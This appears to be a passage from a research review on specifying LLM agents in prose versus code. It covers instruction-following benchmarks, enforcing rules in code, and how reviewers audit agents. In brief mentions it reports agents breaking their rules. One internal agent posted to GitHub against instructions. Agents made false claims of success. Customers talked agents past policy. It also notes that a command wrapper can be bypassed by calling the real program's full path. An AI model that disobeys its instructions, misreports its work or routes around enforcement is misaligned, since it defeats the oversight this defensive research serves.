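When a specification is compiled into rules in advance, its wording can affect the rules only when they are built or rebuilt. *Text2NGAC* (2026) describes a system that translates written access policies into formal rules. In its test, one model paraphrased policy sentences and another discarded paraphrases that had changed the meaning. Accuracy on the remaining 38 sentences was 7.9 points lower than with the original wording, but with so few sentences, the true drop could be anywhere from zero to about 20 points. The worked examples in the system's prompts also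 matched the style of the original sentences, which may have put the paraphrases at a disadvantage.

### The missing comparison

None of the direct comparisons of prose and code in earlier sections appears to have tested a reworded specification. Zhang et al. reworded the user's requests but not the procedure. Pan et al. and Dennis et al. each compared one prose text with one code version, so either version may have done better or worse because of how it happened to be worded.

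An experiment to fill this gap could use a longer version of the refund procedure, with real tools and a database that code can check. The researchers would write ten versions of the text, and reviewers would confirm that each leads to the same decisions on a list of borderline cases, such as lost parcels and refunds of exactly $200. They would then build four agents from each version:

- a prose agent with the full text in its prompt
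- a graph whose node prompts use that version's sentences
- a hand-written program with fixed control flow, in which only the questions to the model change
- a program that a coding agent writes from that version

All four would use the same model, tools and limits on time and tokens. Running each version five times on 100 requests would take 5,000 conversations per design. These would cost about $500 at 10 cents each, a price within the range Dennis and colleagues reported. The last design would also need several builds from each version, because Jiahao Wang and colleagues found that builds from identical instructions could score from 33 to 90.

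The experiment should include one deliberate change in meaning, such as "$200 or more" instead of "above $200", and enough requests at exactly $200 to measure its effect. If the results for those requests didn't change, the test would be too insensitive to support any conclusion about paraphrases.

The researchers could then use the variance calculation from the example above to estimate the effect of wording in each design, and compare that effect with the average difference between designs. If the graph scored 4 points higher than the prose agent on average, but the ten prose versions differed by 8 points beyond the rerun baseline, rewriting the paragraph might help as much as building the graph.

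## Which rules can be left in the instructions, and which need enforcement in code?

A rule in the instructions works only if the model follows it, however well it is worded. Coding agents follow most unenforced rules, but they seldom follow every rule that applies to a task. Code can block a forbidden action every time, provided it can detect the action from the data available to it. Enforcement in code therefore suits rules with clear conditions and serious consequences if broken, such as a limit on refunds, while rules that require judgement mostly have to stay in the instructions.

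### How often agents follow all their rules

*OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents follow instructions on 217 coding tasks. The instructions came from several places at once, including the system prompt (the harness's standing instructions to the model), the user's request, project files such as AGENTS.md, and skill files. Each task had a checklist averaging 33 yes-or-no items, and three models judged from the record of each run whether the agent had satisfied each item. The test covered three harnesses and eight models, five of which are shown in the table.

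| Model | Checklist items satisfied | Tasks with every item satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.6% | 28.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 83.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.1% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.9% | 14.7% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 79.8% | 9.7% |

If Opus had an independent 85.6% chance of satisfying each of 33 items, it would satisfy all of them in fewer than 1% of tasks. Items that never became relevant didn't count, so each run had fewer than 33, but even with 20 items the figure would be under 5%. The violations must therefore be concentrated in some tasks, with none in others.

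The second column is a harsh measure, because one missed formatting rule fails a task just as a serious violation does. Scoring errors also add up. If the judges wrongly failed 1% of items, about 28% of flawless runs would fail at least one of 33. A human audit of the checklists found slightly under 5% of items ambiguous or otherwise faulty, which could mean one or more per task. The true rate of full compliance is therefore probably somewhat higher than the table shows.

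Models had particular trouble following rules from skill files. Opus 4.5 followed all of these rules in 58% of the relevant tasks, and MiniMax-M2.1 in only 12%. Most models, though not Opus 4.5, also complied less in longer sessions, but this may be because longer sessions involve harder tasks.

Ding and colleagues also wrote 32 tasks in which two instructions contradicted each other. Every model usually followed the system prompt over the project's files (61% to 94% of the time) and the user's request over the project's files (67% to 96%). When the system prompt conflicted with the user's request, models followed the system prompt 36% to 60% of the time, depending on the model. These rates come from few tasks, but they suggest that an AGENTS.md file is a poor place for a rule that users may want to break, and that moving the rule to the system prompt offers only limited protection.

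Agents can correct many violations once they know about them. When four models received a list of the failed items and tried again, full compliance rose by 7 to 17 points. Part of that gain might come from the second attempt alone.

Agents also break written rules outside benchmarks. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its internal agents had posted to public GitHub against its instructions.

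### Why long lists of rules fail

Small failure rates compound across rules as they do across steps. An agent that follows each of 80 rules 95% of the time would follow all of them less than 2% of the time, if its lapses were independent. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found a similar pattern. As the number of instructions grew, models' accuracy on each one declined fairly little, but the share of answers that satisfied all of them kept falling.

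*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested prompts with 10 to 160 rules that a program could check. The experiment varied the format of the list and whether the rules appeared in the system prompt or the user's message. According to *Instruction Capacity* (2026), which reviews this research, almost every answer from each of the five models broke at least one rule once there were 80, regardless of how the rules were presented.

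Models also get worse at following each rule when they are given many. In IFScale, a benchmark from 2025, a model writes a report that must contain up to 500 specified keywords. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) rescored 5,993 of these reports from 24 model configurations. With 10 keywords, every configuration included at least 92% of them. With 500, the share ranged from 7% to 69%. Few agents have 500 rules, and including a word is easier than applying a refund policy, so these percentages don't apply directly to most agents. However, *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that performance dropped distinctly in nearly all the models it tested once a prompt contained more than 15 constraints, and an ordinary company policy easily contains more than that.

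Junjia Qi and colleagues, who want a program to direct every step, use this as an argument against long skill files. Their example is a skill with more than twenty rules on matters such as file names and the order of writing. They argue that past some point, each new rule competes with the others for the model's attention, so adding rules can make the agent less predictable.

Some remedies take less work than moving the rules into code. *Instruction Capacity* reports that repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often restores compliance to 90–100%. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) tested a single model call that rewrites a list of instructions, merging duplicates and noting which rule takes precedence when two conflict. The rewrite helped weak models a lot, but either made no difference to strong ones or worsened their results.

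### What AGENTS.md files change

Most research on AGENTS.md files has measured whether they help agents write correct code, not whether agents obey them. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four combinations of coding agent and model. It used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a subset of the older SWE-bench, and 138 new tasks from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written such files. Each agent attempted each task once per condition.

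Files written by a model lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the SWE-bench tasks and by 2 points on the new ones. The developers' own files raised it by 2.4 points. All three changes could easily be due to chance. The model-written files increased costs by 20% and 23%, respectively, because the agents took more steps.

Gloaguen and colleagues found that the agents followed the instructions well, which led them to explore and test more. The files changed how the agents worked without making their code much more likely to pass. The researchers recommend that developers write only what an agent can't find elsewhere in the project, such as unusual conventions.

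In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran a smaller experiment with Claude Code (using Claude Sonnet 4.6) and Codex (using GPT-5.5). The agents worked without a context file, with the whole file in every prompt, or with a set of project notes they could open when needed.

| What the agent had | Claude Code, 15 tasks | Codex, 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No project guidance | 53.3% | 58.8% |
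| Whole AGENTS.md file | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Notes to open when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but with so few tasks the experiment had a 43% chance of missing even a true 30-point effect. Khatri's review of near misses is more informative. In one, the agent was asked to refresh a login token before it expired but instead wrote code that retried after a failure. A file of project conventions wouldn't have prevented that design mistake.

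One specific warning did seem to change behavior. The file for the opshin project mentioned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite 3.7 times per task without the file, 2.4 times with it, and 1.7 times with the notes. Khatri noticed this after the fact, based on only four or five tasks, so it needs confirmation.

Khatri also cites earlier work by Lulla and colleagues, who found that AGENTS.md files made agents faster and reduced their output. This seems to conflict with the higher costs that Gloaguen and colleagues measured. Khatri suggests the results differ because the two teams tested different families of agents, but Gloaguen and colleagues tested Codex as well as Claude Code, so this can't be the whole explanation. Differences in the files and tasks probably matter too.

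### How code enforces a rule

Enforcement happens between the model's request for an action and the action itself. In the refund shop, it could work like this:

1. The model requests `issue_refund` for the $240 lamp.
2. The harness holds the request and runs a check first.
3. The check looks up the amount and whether a manager has approved the refund. It uses the shop's own records, because the model's account of them could be wrong.
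4. The code compares these facts with the rule.
5. The harness then runs the function, blocks it, asks a person, or returns an error that tells the model what is missing.

With the last option, the model can call `ask_manager` and try again, so the agent can still choose how to proceed while the code controls one action.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, proposed an early general notation for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, one or more conditions to check, and a response. The manager rule might look roughly like this:

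```
rule @large_refund
trigger issue_refund
check
  amount_above_200
  !manager_approved
enforce
  invoke_action(ask_manager)
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", and the response takes effect only if every condition is true. A developer still has to write the code that checks conditions such as whether a manager has approved. The response can also be to stop the agent, ask the user, or have the model reconsider. Having the model reconsider isn't strictly enforcement, because the model still makes the decision.

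Haoyu Wang and colleagues tested the rules on agents that write code, control a simulated household robot or drive a simulated car. In the coding test, they gave the agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run a program for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%. The paper's headline figure of over 90% matches these counts only if two kinds of task are left out, in which the programs turned out not to contain the intended fault. Of the 333 flagged programs, 58 turned out to be harmless.

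With the rules in place, the household robot carried out none of the dangerous tasks, such as pouring water on a laptop. It completed 54.3% of the safe tasks, down from 58.6% without the rules. These results show that the mechanism works when somebody has written the right rule. They are weaker evidence about unforeseen dangers, because Haoyu Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested.

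### Turning an instruction file into checks

Writing rules by hand takes work, but many projects already have them in AGENTS.md. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) presents a system that reads such a file and has models write a check for each rule. The system keeps the headings, so "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" doesn't apply to the rest of the project. For a rule about a command, the check is a wrapper around that command. For example, the VS Code editor project forbids `npm run compile`, so when an agent types it, the wrapper blocks it and tells the agent which build output to look at instead. Other checks search the code for forbidden patterns or trace which parts of the project import which.

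Sharma tested this on the 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks with GPT-5.2. The projects had no AGENTS.md files, so a model wrote them from each project's existing guidelines. One agent had only the written rules. The other two also received up to five rounds of feedback, one from a model acting as critic and the other from the coded checks.

| Feedback | Final code with no detected violations | Tasks solved |
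|---|---|---|
| None, only the written rules | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| A model's criticism | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Coded checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

When the agent had only written rules, a third of its solutions broke at least one, which is consistent with the OctoBench results. But the compliance column is biased toward the coded checks, because the same checks were used both to give the agent feedback and to score its final code. In the critic model's review of the finished work, 30.1% of solutions were free of violations with coded checks, compared with 29.2% without any feedback.

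The critic's 50.3% is also questionable. The paper reports 151 clean solutions out of 300 and an average of 1.01 violations for this agent under both the coded checks and the critic. Two such different methods are unlikely to agree exactly, so one set of figures may have replaced the other by mistake.

The share of tasks solved is better evidence, because it comes from the benchmark's own tests. The coded checks led to 13 more solved tasks than no feedback (p = 0.031). Extra rounds alone don't explain this. The agent with the critic averaged more rounds (2.9, compared with 1.7 for the coded checks) but solved slightly fewer tasks than the agent without feedback. Following the rules more strictly at least didn't make the agent solve fewer tasks, though it took longer, averaging 422 seconds per task compared with 328.

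The wrapper guards against carelessness, and Sharma doesn't present it as a security barrier. When an agent calls the command by name, the system finds the wrapper first, but an agent that called the real program by its full path would bypass it.

### Checking the order of steps

A check on one action can't enforce a procedure whose earlier steps also matter. Kang and colleagues explain this limit in their paper on PolicyGuide, the system in which a second model follows the policy as a graph. Even a perfect checker can guarantee the procedure only if it reviews the agent's action, before it takes effect, at every point where the agent could first depart from the procedure. A checker that reviews only refunds would miss departures at earlier steps.

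PolicyGuide doesn't meet this condition either, because its second model reviews the conversation only after each customer message and after one intercepted change. But it covers much more of the procedure than a check on changes alone. Kang and colleagues compared four set-ups on τ²-bench with GPT-5.4. The table shows average success over four attempts on the airline tasks. The agent should refuse a request in 24 of these tasks and make a permitted change in 26.

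| Set-up | Correct refusals | Permitted changes completed | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 86.5% | 43.3% | 64.0% |
| ToolGuard: code checks each change | 96.9% | 21.2% | 57.5% |
| PolicyGuard: a model checks each change | 100.0% | 44.2% | 71.0% |
| PolicyGuide: a model tracks the whole procedure | 97.9% | 58.7% | 77.5% |

ToolGuard made the agent better at refusing forbidden changes but much worse at making permitted ones. However, the agent completed five of the 26 permitted tasks (19.2%) on all four attempts, the Pass^4 measure, both with and without ToolGuard. The coded checks therefore seem to have hurt mainly on tasks that the agent would otherwise have completed on only some attempts.

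The telecom tasks show the value of tracking the order of steps. Kang and colleagues count 54% of the requirements in the telecom policy as concerning order, compared with under 5% in airline and retail. On the full set of telecom tasks, PolicyGuide raised Pass^4 from 19.3% to 61.4%, while PolicyGuard reached only 20.2%. In retail, PolicyGuide's gain was less than two points and not statistically significant.

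Kang and colleagues also checked whether telecom agents both reached the correct result and followed the required procedure, such as diagnosing a fault before trying to fix it. Without a safeguard, 17.5% of 160 runs did both, compared with 13.1% with PolicyGuard and 56.2% with PolicyGuide.

Customers can also try to talk an agent into breaking a rule. In 80 airline conversations where a simulated customer made false claims about eligibility, the customer succeeded 16 times without a safeguard, 10 times with PolicyGuard and 7 times with PolicyGuide. The results for the two safeguards are too close to rank them, but both suggest that requiring evidence from the company's records before making a change helps.

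### A case where the written rule was enough

A model can apply a written rule perfectly when the rule is simple and the model has nothing else to do. Summers and Wu (2026) tested this in *Data Flow Control* with a database of 1,000 items, each in state A, B or C. An item could move from A to B and from B to A or C, but could never leave C. They ran 1,000 updates, 30% of which broke these rules. GPT-5.2 read a description of the rules and judged whether each update was allowed. A coded rule inside the database did the same job.

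GPT-5.2 and the coded rule both stopped every invalid update and allowed every valid one, but the coded rule was about 100 times faster. The test included roughly 300 invalid updates, so GPT-5.2's true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would matter to a bank that processes millions of updates.

GPT-5.2 was a separate checker here. An agent that had to remember the same rule during a long task might well do worse, as the OctoBench results suggest. Summers and Wu also had models check the results of 13 database queries against 1 to 32 simple rules, such as a cap on an average quantity. The models became less reliable as the rules and data grew, while the coded rules stayed correct. The models saw only the first 100 rows of each result, so they sometimes lacked the information they needed.

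If code can express a rule this simple, there is little reason to pay for a model call on every action. The result is more useful for rules that are hard to code. For those, it suggests asking a separate model one narrow question when the agent acts.

### What enforcement cannot do

Some rules have no condition that code can test. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026), an essay on applying programming-language ideas to agents, gives the example of a cooking agent that must not use rotten food. Code can block the step once the food is classified as rotten, but a model that makes mistakes may have to classify it. ContextCov has the same problem with VS Code's rule that one component must not use another's storage keys just to change that component. A model judges whether new code breaks the rule, and ContextCov only issues a warning because the model may be wrong.

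A check can also enforce the wrong rule. When Sharma ran ContextCov's checks on the projects' existing code and had people review 384 of the reported violations, about 17% were false alarms. Some checks are deliberately strict. The instruction "Use pnpm" names one tool for installing packages, and ContextCov blocks three others (npm, yarn and bun) everywhere in the project. Sharma argues that a developer will notice a false alarm and clarify the instruction file, whereas a missed violation can go unnoticed. This works for a software team that reads the error messages, but a customer whose valid request fails can't correct the rule.

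Rules written by a model also have gaps. In Haoyu Wang and colleagues' test, OpenAI's o1 wrote rules for the household robot from a few examples. Of the tasks these rules flagged, 95.6% were dangerous, but the rules caught only 71.0% of the dangerous tasks. For the simulated car, o1's rules prevented violations in five of eight traffic scenarios, while the hand-written rules prevented them in all eight.

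Even an accurate rule covers only the events its author thought to include. Barke and Murali describe an email agent that must read a message before it replies. The agent could satisfy this rule and still leak a password between reading and replying. A list of permitted actions is safer here than a list of forbidden ones, but it blocks harmless actions that nobody thought to add.

The record of events can be ambiguous too. Suppose an agent must release a file before any agent can open it again, and it hands the file to a helper. The same actions comply with the rule if the log records the release before the helper starts, but break it if the log records the release after the helper finishes.

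The biggest drawback of enforcement is often that it blocks legitimate requests. The effect was small for the household robot, but ToolGuard roughly halved the share of permitted airline changes that the agent completed. A more flexible checker can also make this kind of mistake. Kang and colleagues audited 18 failures that occurred with PolicyGuide and traced ten to the second model transferring the customer too early. A test that counts only prevented violations would miss this problem and give a perfect score to an agent that refused every request.

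### Dividing up the refund rules

A developer can make this choice separately for each rule. For the refund shop, with two rules added about identity and tone, it might look like this:

| Rule | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never refund a final-sale item | Code inside `issue_refund` | A field in the order record settles the question |
| Get approval for refunds above $200 | Code inside `issue_refund` | The amount and the approval are both on record |
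| Confirm the customer's identity before discussing an order | Code inside `look_up_order` | The model can't disclose a record it hasn't received |
| Be generous when the item arrived damaged | Instructions, with a maximum amount in code | The decision takes judgement, but code can limit the loss |
| Explain refusals politely | Instructions | Code can't measure politeness, and a lapse costs little |

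The identity rule shows that a rule about the order of steps doesn't always need a graph. If the later step requires a tool, the tool can be coded to return an error until the earlier step is complete. Telecom support is harder because many of its steps are instructions to the customer, so there is no tool call to block.

Commercial products combine the two forms as well. Salesforce, for example, has added Agent Script to the plain-language instructions of its agents.

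When a rule moves into code, the prompt may still need to mention it. An agent whose prompt omits the $200 limit could promise a customer $240 and then fail to pay. One sentence in the prompt prevents that, and the detailed conditions can go in the error message, as in ContextCov, where the agent sees the exact rule when it tries to break it. This keeps the instructions short, which should also help the model follow the rules that can't be written in code.

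## What can a reviewer learn from reading the specification?

In many companies, someone other than the developer has to approve an agent before it handles real cases. That reviewer may want to know what the builders intended, what the agent will do or, after a complaint, what it did. The builders' intentions are usually easier to understand from prose than from code. Code lets the reviewer predict the agent's actions with more confidence and makes some kinds of record easier to keep, but neither form lets a reviewer predict what a model will answer.

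### What the builders intended

Anyone who runs a shop can read the refund paragraph and object to it. Reading the refund program takes some knowledge of Python, and real harnesses are far longer than its dozen lines. Pan and colleagues report that one of their harnesses was 60,100 tokens long in code and 2,900 in prose, and another was 10,500 in code and 800 in prose. A reviewer could read the 2,900-token version in about ten minutes.

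These figures exaggerate how much shorter the prose is, because the documents leave out the runtime and the scripts they depend on. A harness document might require the agent to test its work before stopping, but a reader would have to open the script to learn what the tests cover.

Barke and Murali make the same point about agents in general. They argue that an agent's "program" is spread across its prompts, tools, memory and policies, and that parts which look harmless separately can fail together. For example, a prompt might tell an agent to issue refunds even though none of its tools can show whether the shop has received the returned item. Some agents also revise their own memory or instructions as they work, so the text a reviewer approved may no longer be in use a week later.

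The text in the file may also differ from the text the model receives. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024), a study of how prompts change in open-source projects, includes a prompt for picking a link to a data set from a reputable website. The prompt has blanks for the user's query and a list of Google results, which software fills in during the run, so a reviewer reading the file sees the instruction but not the search results.

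Code shows exactly what a program does but often not why. The refund program counts 30 days from delivery, and nothing in it shows whether the shop wanted that or the programmer guessed. But a reviewer can tell when code leaves out a check. The refund program never checks that the order belongs to the customer who wrote in, so unless `look_up_order` does this, no check takes place. The plain-language paragraph doesn't mention this check either, but a model might do it anyway, so a reviewer can't tell whether the omission matters.

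### What the agent will do

A prose document influences how an agent works. In the first edition of their paper, Pan and colleagues tested a document that told the agent to develop several candidate fixes for each software problem and compare them. The agent made an average of 414 model calls per task with the document and 34 without it, but 110 of the 125 tasks had the same result either way. A reader of the document could have predicted that the agent would run for much longer, but not which tasks it would solve.

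The revised edition measures more closely whether the prose versions kept the original workflow. Workflow preservation compares a prose version's workflow with the code harness's, and related scores cover which stages ran and in what order. Handoff recall concerns the information parent agents pass to their children. Pan and colleagues describe these measures as one-way similarities to the code harness, which presumably means a prose version loses points for what it leaves out but not for what it adds.

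The prose versions scored about 0.67 and 0.63 for workflow preservation, and 0.32 and 0.55 for handoff recall. Pan and colleagues give no formula, so 0.67 doesn't necessarily mean that the agent carried out two-thirds of the steps. The two recall scores can't be compared because the method differed between the plain-prompt and runtime conditions. The plain prompt also has no runtime policy that requires delegation, so a run may contain few handoffs to measure.

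The main difficulty for a reviewer who approves only the text is that the scores compare prose agents with the code, not with the document. Some of the original workflow may have been lost when the researchers condensed thousands of lines into a few pages. If so, an agent could follow its document perfectly and still score well below 1. The rest of the loss could come from the agent ignoring or reinterpreting the text. The OctoBench checklists are closer to what a reviewer needs because they compare an agent's behavior with its written instructions. Agents seldom satisfied every item on them.

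The low handoff scores still matter to a reviewer. Suppose a specification requires an independent check of every refund above $200. To decide whether to approve a refund, the checker may need the order record and the customer's message. If the parent agent passes on only its own summary, the check takes place as described but is much less useful. A good task score wouldn't reveal this, because the prose versions did about as well as the code on most benchmarks despite the differences in workflow. Pan and colleagues advise checking an agent's behavior in runs instead of inferring it from the text.

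Even people who write prompts for a living find it hard to predict what a prompt will do. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 developers who build software around prompts for *Prompts Are Programs Too!*. The developers learned how a model would respond mainly by trial and error, and their expectations remained unreliable even after they had written dozens of prompts and revised each many times. They found that tiny details mattered, that interdependent prompts were hard to change separately, and that it was difficult to trace a bad result to the part of the prompt that caused it.

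The interviews were about older models and had no comparison group of ordinary programmers, so they don't show how much harder prompts are to predict than code. But the developers could run their prompts as often as they liked, and a reviewer who only reads the text has less information than they did.

A reviewer who reads the code can see firm limits on what can happen, such as the 30-day cut-off in the refund program, but can't see how often the model will extract the wrong order number. Fu and colleagues favor code but describe a similar limit. They don't count human intent or a model's internal reasoning as code, and say that code lets people inspect only selected aspects of them.

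The code harness that failed on Terminal-Bench shows how a model can make readable code behave unexpectedly. To finish a task, the model had to call a tool named `task_complete`, read a checklist, and call the tool again. A reviewer could have found this rule in the program, but gpt-5.4-mini often answered the checklist with the word "DONE" and no tool call. The program then warned that it had received no tool call, the model ran a harmless command to supply one, and the process started over.

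Of the 66 runs that timed out, 21 had already solved their task. One of them used 186 rounds and 5.4 million input tokens before it reached the one-hour limit. Pan and colleagues found the cause in the record of the runs. The harness had worked well with Claude Opus 4.6, so a reviewer would not have foreseen the problem from its code or earlier results.

### Checks that go beyond reading

Software teams don't rely on reading alone. They have standard checks for code, and each can tell a reviewer something about the refund program.

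| Check | What it can establish | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Type check | The order number has the form that `look_up_order` expects | A well-formed number can belong to the wrong order |
| Test with a fixed model answer | The program declines an order delivered 31 days ago | The real model may give a different answer |
| Version comparison | Somebody changed 30 days to 45 and nothing else | A new model can change the behavior without changing a line |
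| Replay of a recorded run | The program takes the same route when it gets the same model answers and tool results | After an edit, the program may ask a question that has no recorded answer |

The second check replaces the model with a stand-in that always returns the same answer. Pearson and colleagues set up their LangGraph examples to run this way during development. With a stand-in, the refund program has only about five routes to test: the customer doesn't want a refund, the order isn't eligible, the manager refuses, the manager approves, or the amount is too small to need a manager. One test per route, plus a few at the limits of 30 days and $200, would cover nearly all of the control flow.

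A prose agent takes many more runs to test, because a model makes every decision and may decide differently on the same request. If the agent correctly refuses a 31-day-old order in 20 out of 20 attempts, its true failure rate on that request could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 attempts without a failure. The program needs this repeated testing for its one model call, which reads the customer's message, but not for the date comparison.

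Developers can keep prose under version control as easily as code and see exactly which words changed, but it is harder to tell what a prose edit will affect. Changing 30 to 45 in the program affects only orders that arrived between 31 and 45 days ago. In the prose version, every model call receives the changed paragraph, so an edit can affect decisions that seem unrelated, as the added sentence about flawed tests did in *The Troy Moment*.

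With either form, a useful version history has to cover more than the specification. A provider can replace a model, or a developer can rewrite a tool's description, while the refund paragraph stays the same. To find out why the agent behaved differently in May than in April, a reviewer needs the model version, tool descriptions, runtime and settings for both months.

Barke and Murali suggest that software could also check prose agents before they run, by examining the prompt, the tools and the company's policy together. For refunds, they describe three checks:

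- Is each tool call valid in itself? The refund should be more than zero and no more than the order total.
- Does the information exist? An order number should come from the customer or an earlier tool result, so that the model can't invent one.
- Could the agent reach the payment too early? The software would look for any route to `issue_refund` that skips a required step, such as confirming that the item came back.

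The last check is much easier when a program or graph lists the possible routes. If an agent is specified in prose and has unrestricted tools, it can reach nearly every action from the start, so the software would mostly report that the instructions are the only safeguard. Barke and Murali's essay proposes a research agenda and doesn't measure how many faults such checks would find.

Tests and checks can also miss faults when nobody has specified the right result. The open problems that Fu and colleagues list for agents built around code include verification with incomplete feedback and improving a harness without breaking what already works.

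### What the agent did

After a complaint, a reviewer needs a record of the run more than a specification. Graphs help because their nodes divide the run into named steps. In Pearson and colleagues' database example, the graph stores the question, the generated query, any error and the number of attempts. If the first query fails and the second works, a reviewer can see the failure and the repair. Pearson and colleagues recommend making a step its own node if it would be useful in an audit log.

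A graph doesn't automatically produce a complete audit trail. Pearson and colleagues treat it as the developer's job to design a way to keep enough history to reconstruct a run, and their examples don't test this. Even a full record of the refund graph would show that the model answered ELIGIBLE but not why. Any explanation the model wrote would be another output, which may not reflect how it reached its answer.

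The graph can pause so that a reviewer can check an action before it takes effect. In the LangGraph guide's expense-fraud example, the reviewer sees the draft answer, the risk level and the relevant policy passages. After the reviewer responds, the graph writes a decision record. Pearson and colleagues warn that if a developer removes the review step, the run can still end with the status "completed". An auditor who looked only at that status wouldn't know that nobody had reviewed the case.

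A prose agent can leave a detailed record too, since the harness can log every model call and tool result, but the record's length often makes it hard to review. With the document that called for several candidate fixes, the agent averaged 414 model calls and 643 tool calls per task. Child agents made about 91% of the model calls, so a reviewer who read only the parent agent's conversation would miss most of the work.

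Instructions can make such a record easier to use. One of Pan and colleagues' prose modules requires the agent to keep a running history of which child agents it started and which results it accepted. In their first edition, the prose version of the desktop harness also tended to leave better evidence than the code version. It more often saved a file and reopened it, or asked the system to confirm a setting, while the code version often stopped when the screen looked right. The code harness could have required the same evidence, so the benefit probably came from the particular instructions and runtime, not from prose itself. Even so, the detailed event log was missing for two of the 36 prose runs.

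A history that the model writes is also less trustworthy than one that code records, as the false claims of success in AgentSWE showed. If a refund agent writes "manager approved" in its notes, a reviewer should still check the log of tool results for the approval.

Barke and Murali add that a record should show when and where the agent got each fact. An agent might look up an order at the start of a long conversation and pay a refund an hour later, after the order's status has changed. Without those times, a reviewer could wrongly conclude that the agent had read the new status and ignored it.

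Replay is most useful for finding out whether a change would have helped. Suppose a customer complains that the refund program counted from the wrong date. A developer can correct the line, feed in the recorded model answer and order record, and see whether the customer would have received the refund, because the correction doesn't change what the program asks the model. In an agent specified in plain language, correcting the refund paragraph changes the input to every model call, so the recorded answers no longer show what the agent would do. The developer has to run the conversation again, preferably several times, since even identical runs can differ.

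### Whether reviewers find more faults in prose or code

No experiment appears to have put the same faults in prose and code versions of an agent specification and counted how many of them reviewers found. The closest evidence concerns people checking programs written by an agent. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants completed Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent delivered correct code, code that failed the checks because of a fault, or code that passed the checks despite a silent fault.

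Participants readily noticed faults that caused a visible failure, but they often missed silent ones and still felt highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have exposed the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it. This suggests that code helps reviewers most when a test turns a fault into a visible failure, and that passing tests can make reviewers overconfident. A prose specification can't fail a test until an agent runs it, so its faults may be silent more often, but the study didn't examine this.

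AI reviewers have similar problems, and their results depend partly on whether somebody has stated what the code should do. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), four models reviewed five short Python functions, each with one planted fault that was hard to recognise without knowledge of the field. Without a statement of the intended behavior, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the field and the model. The experiment is tiny, and an AI system proposed its design and carried it out, but the result is plausible because a reviewer who doesn't know that the shop counts from delivery has no reason to object to a program that counts from the order date.

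A written statement of intent can also mislead a reviewer who takes it as a description of what the code does. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI agents that review code changes. The agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the fault in only 56.2%. They spent about 75% of their steps reading and searching, and only 8% running code. In one task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a code comment and the change description both stated the intended behavior. The code didn't implement it, but every model approved the faulty condition.
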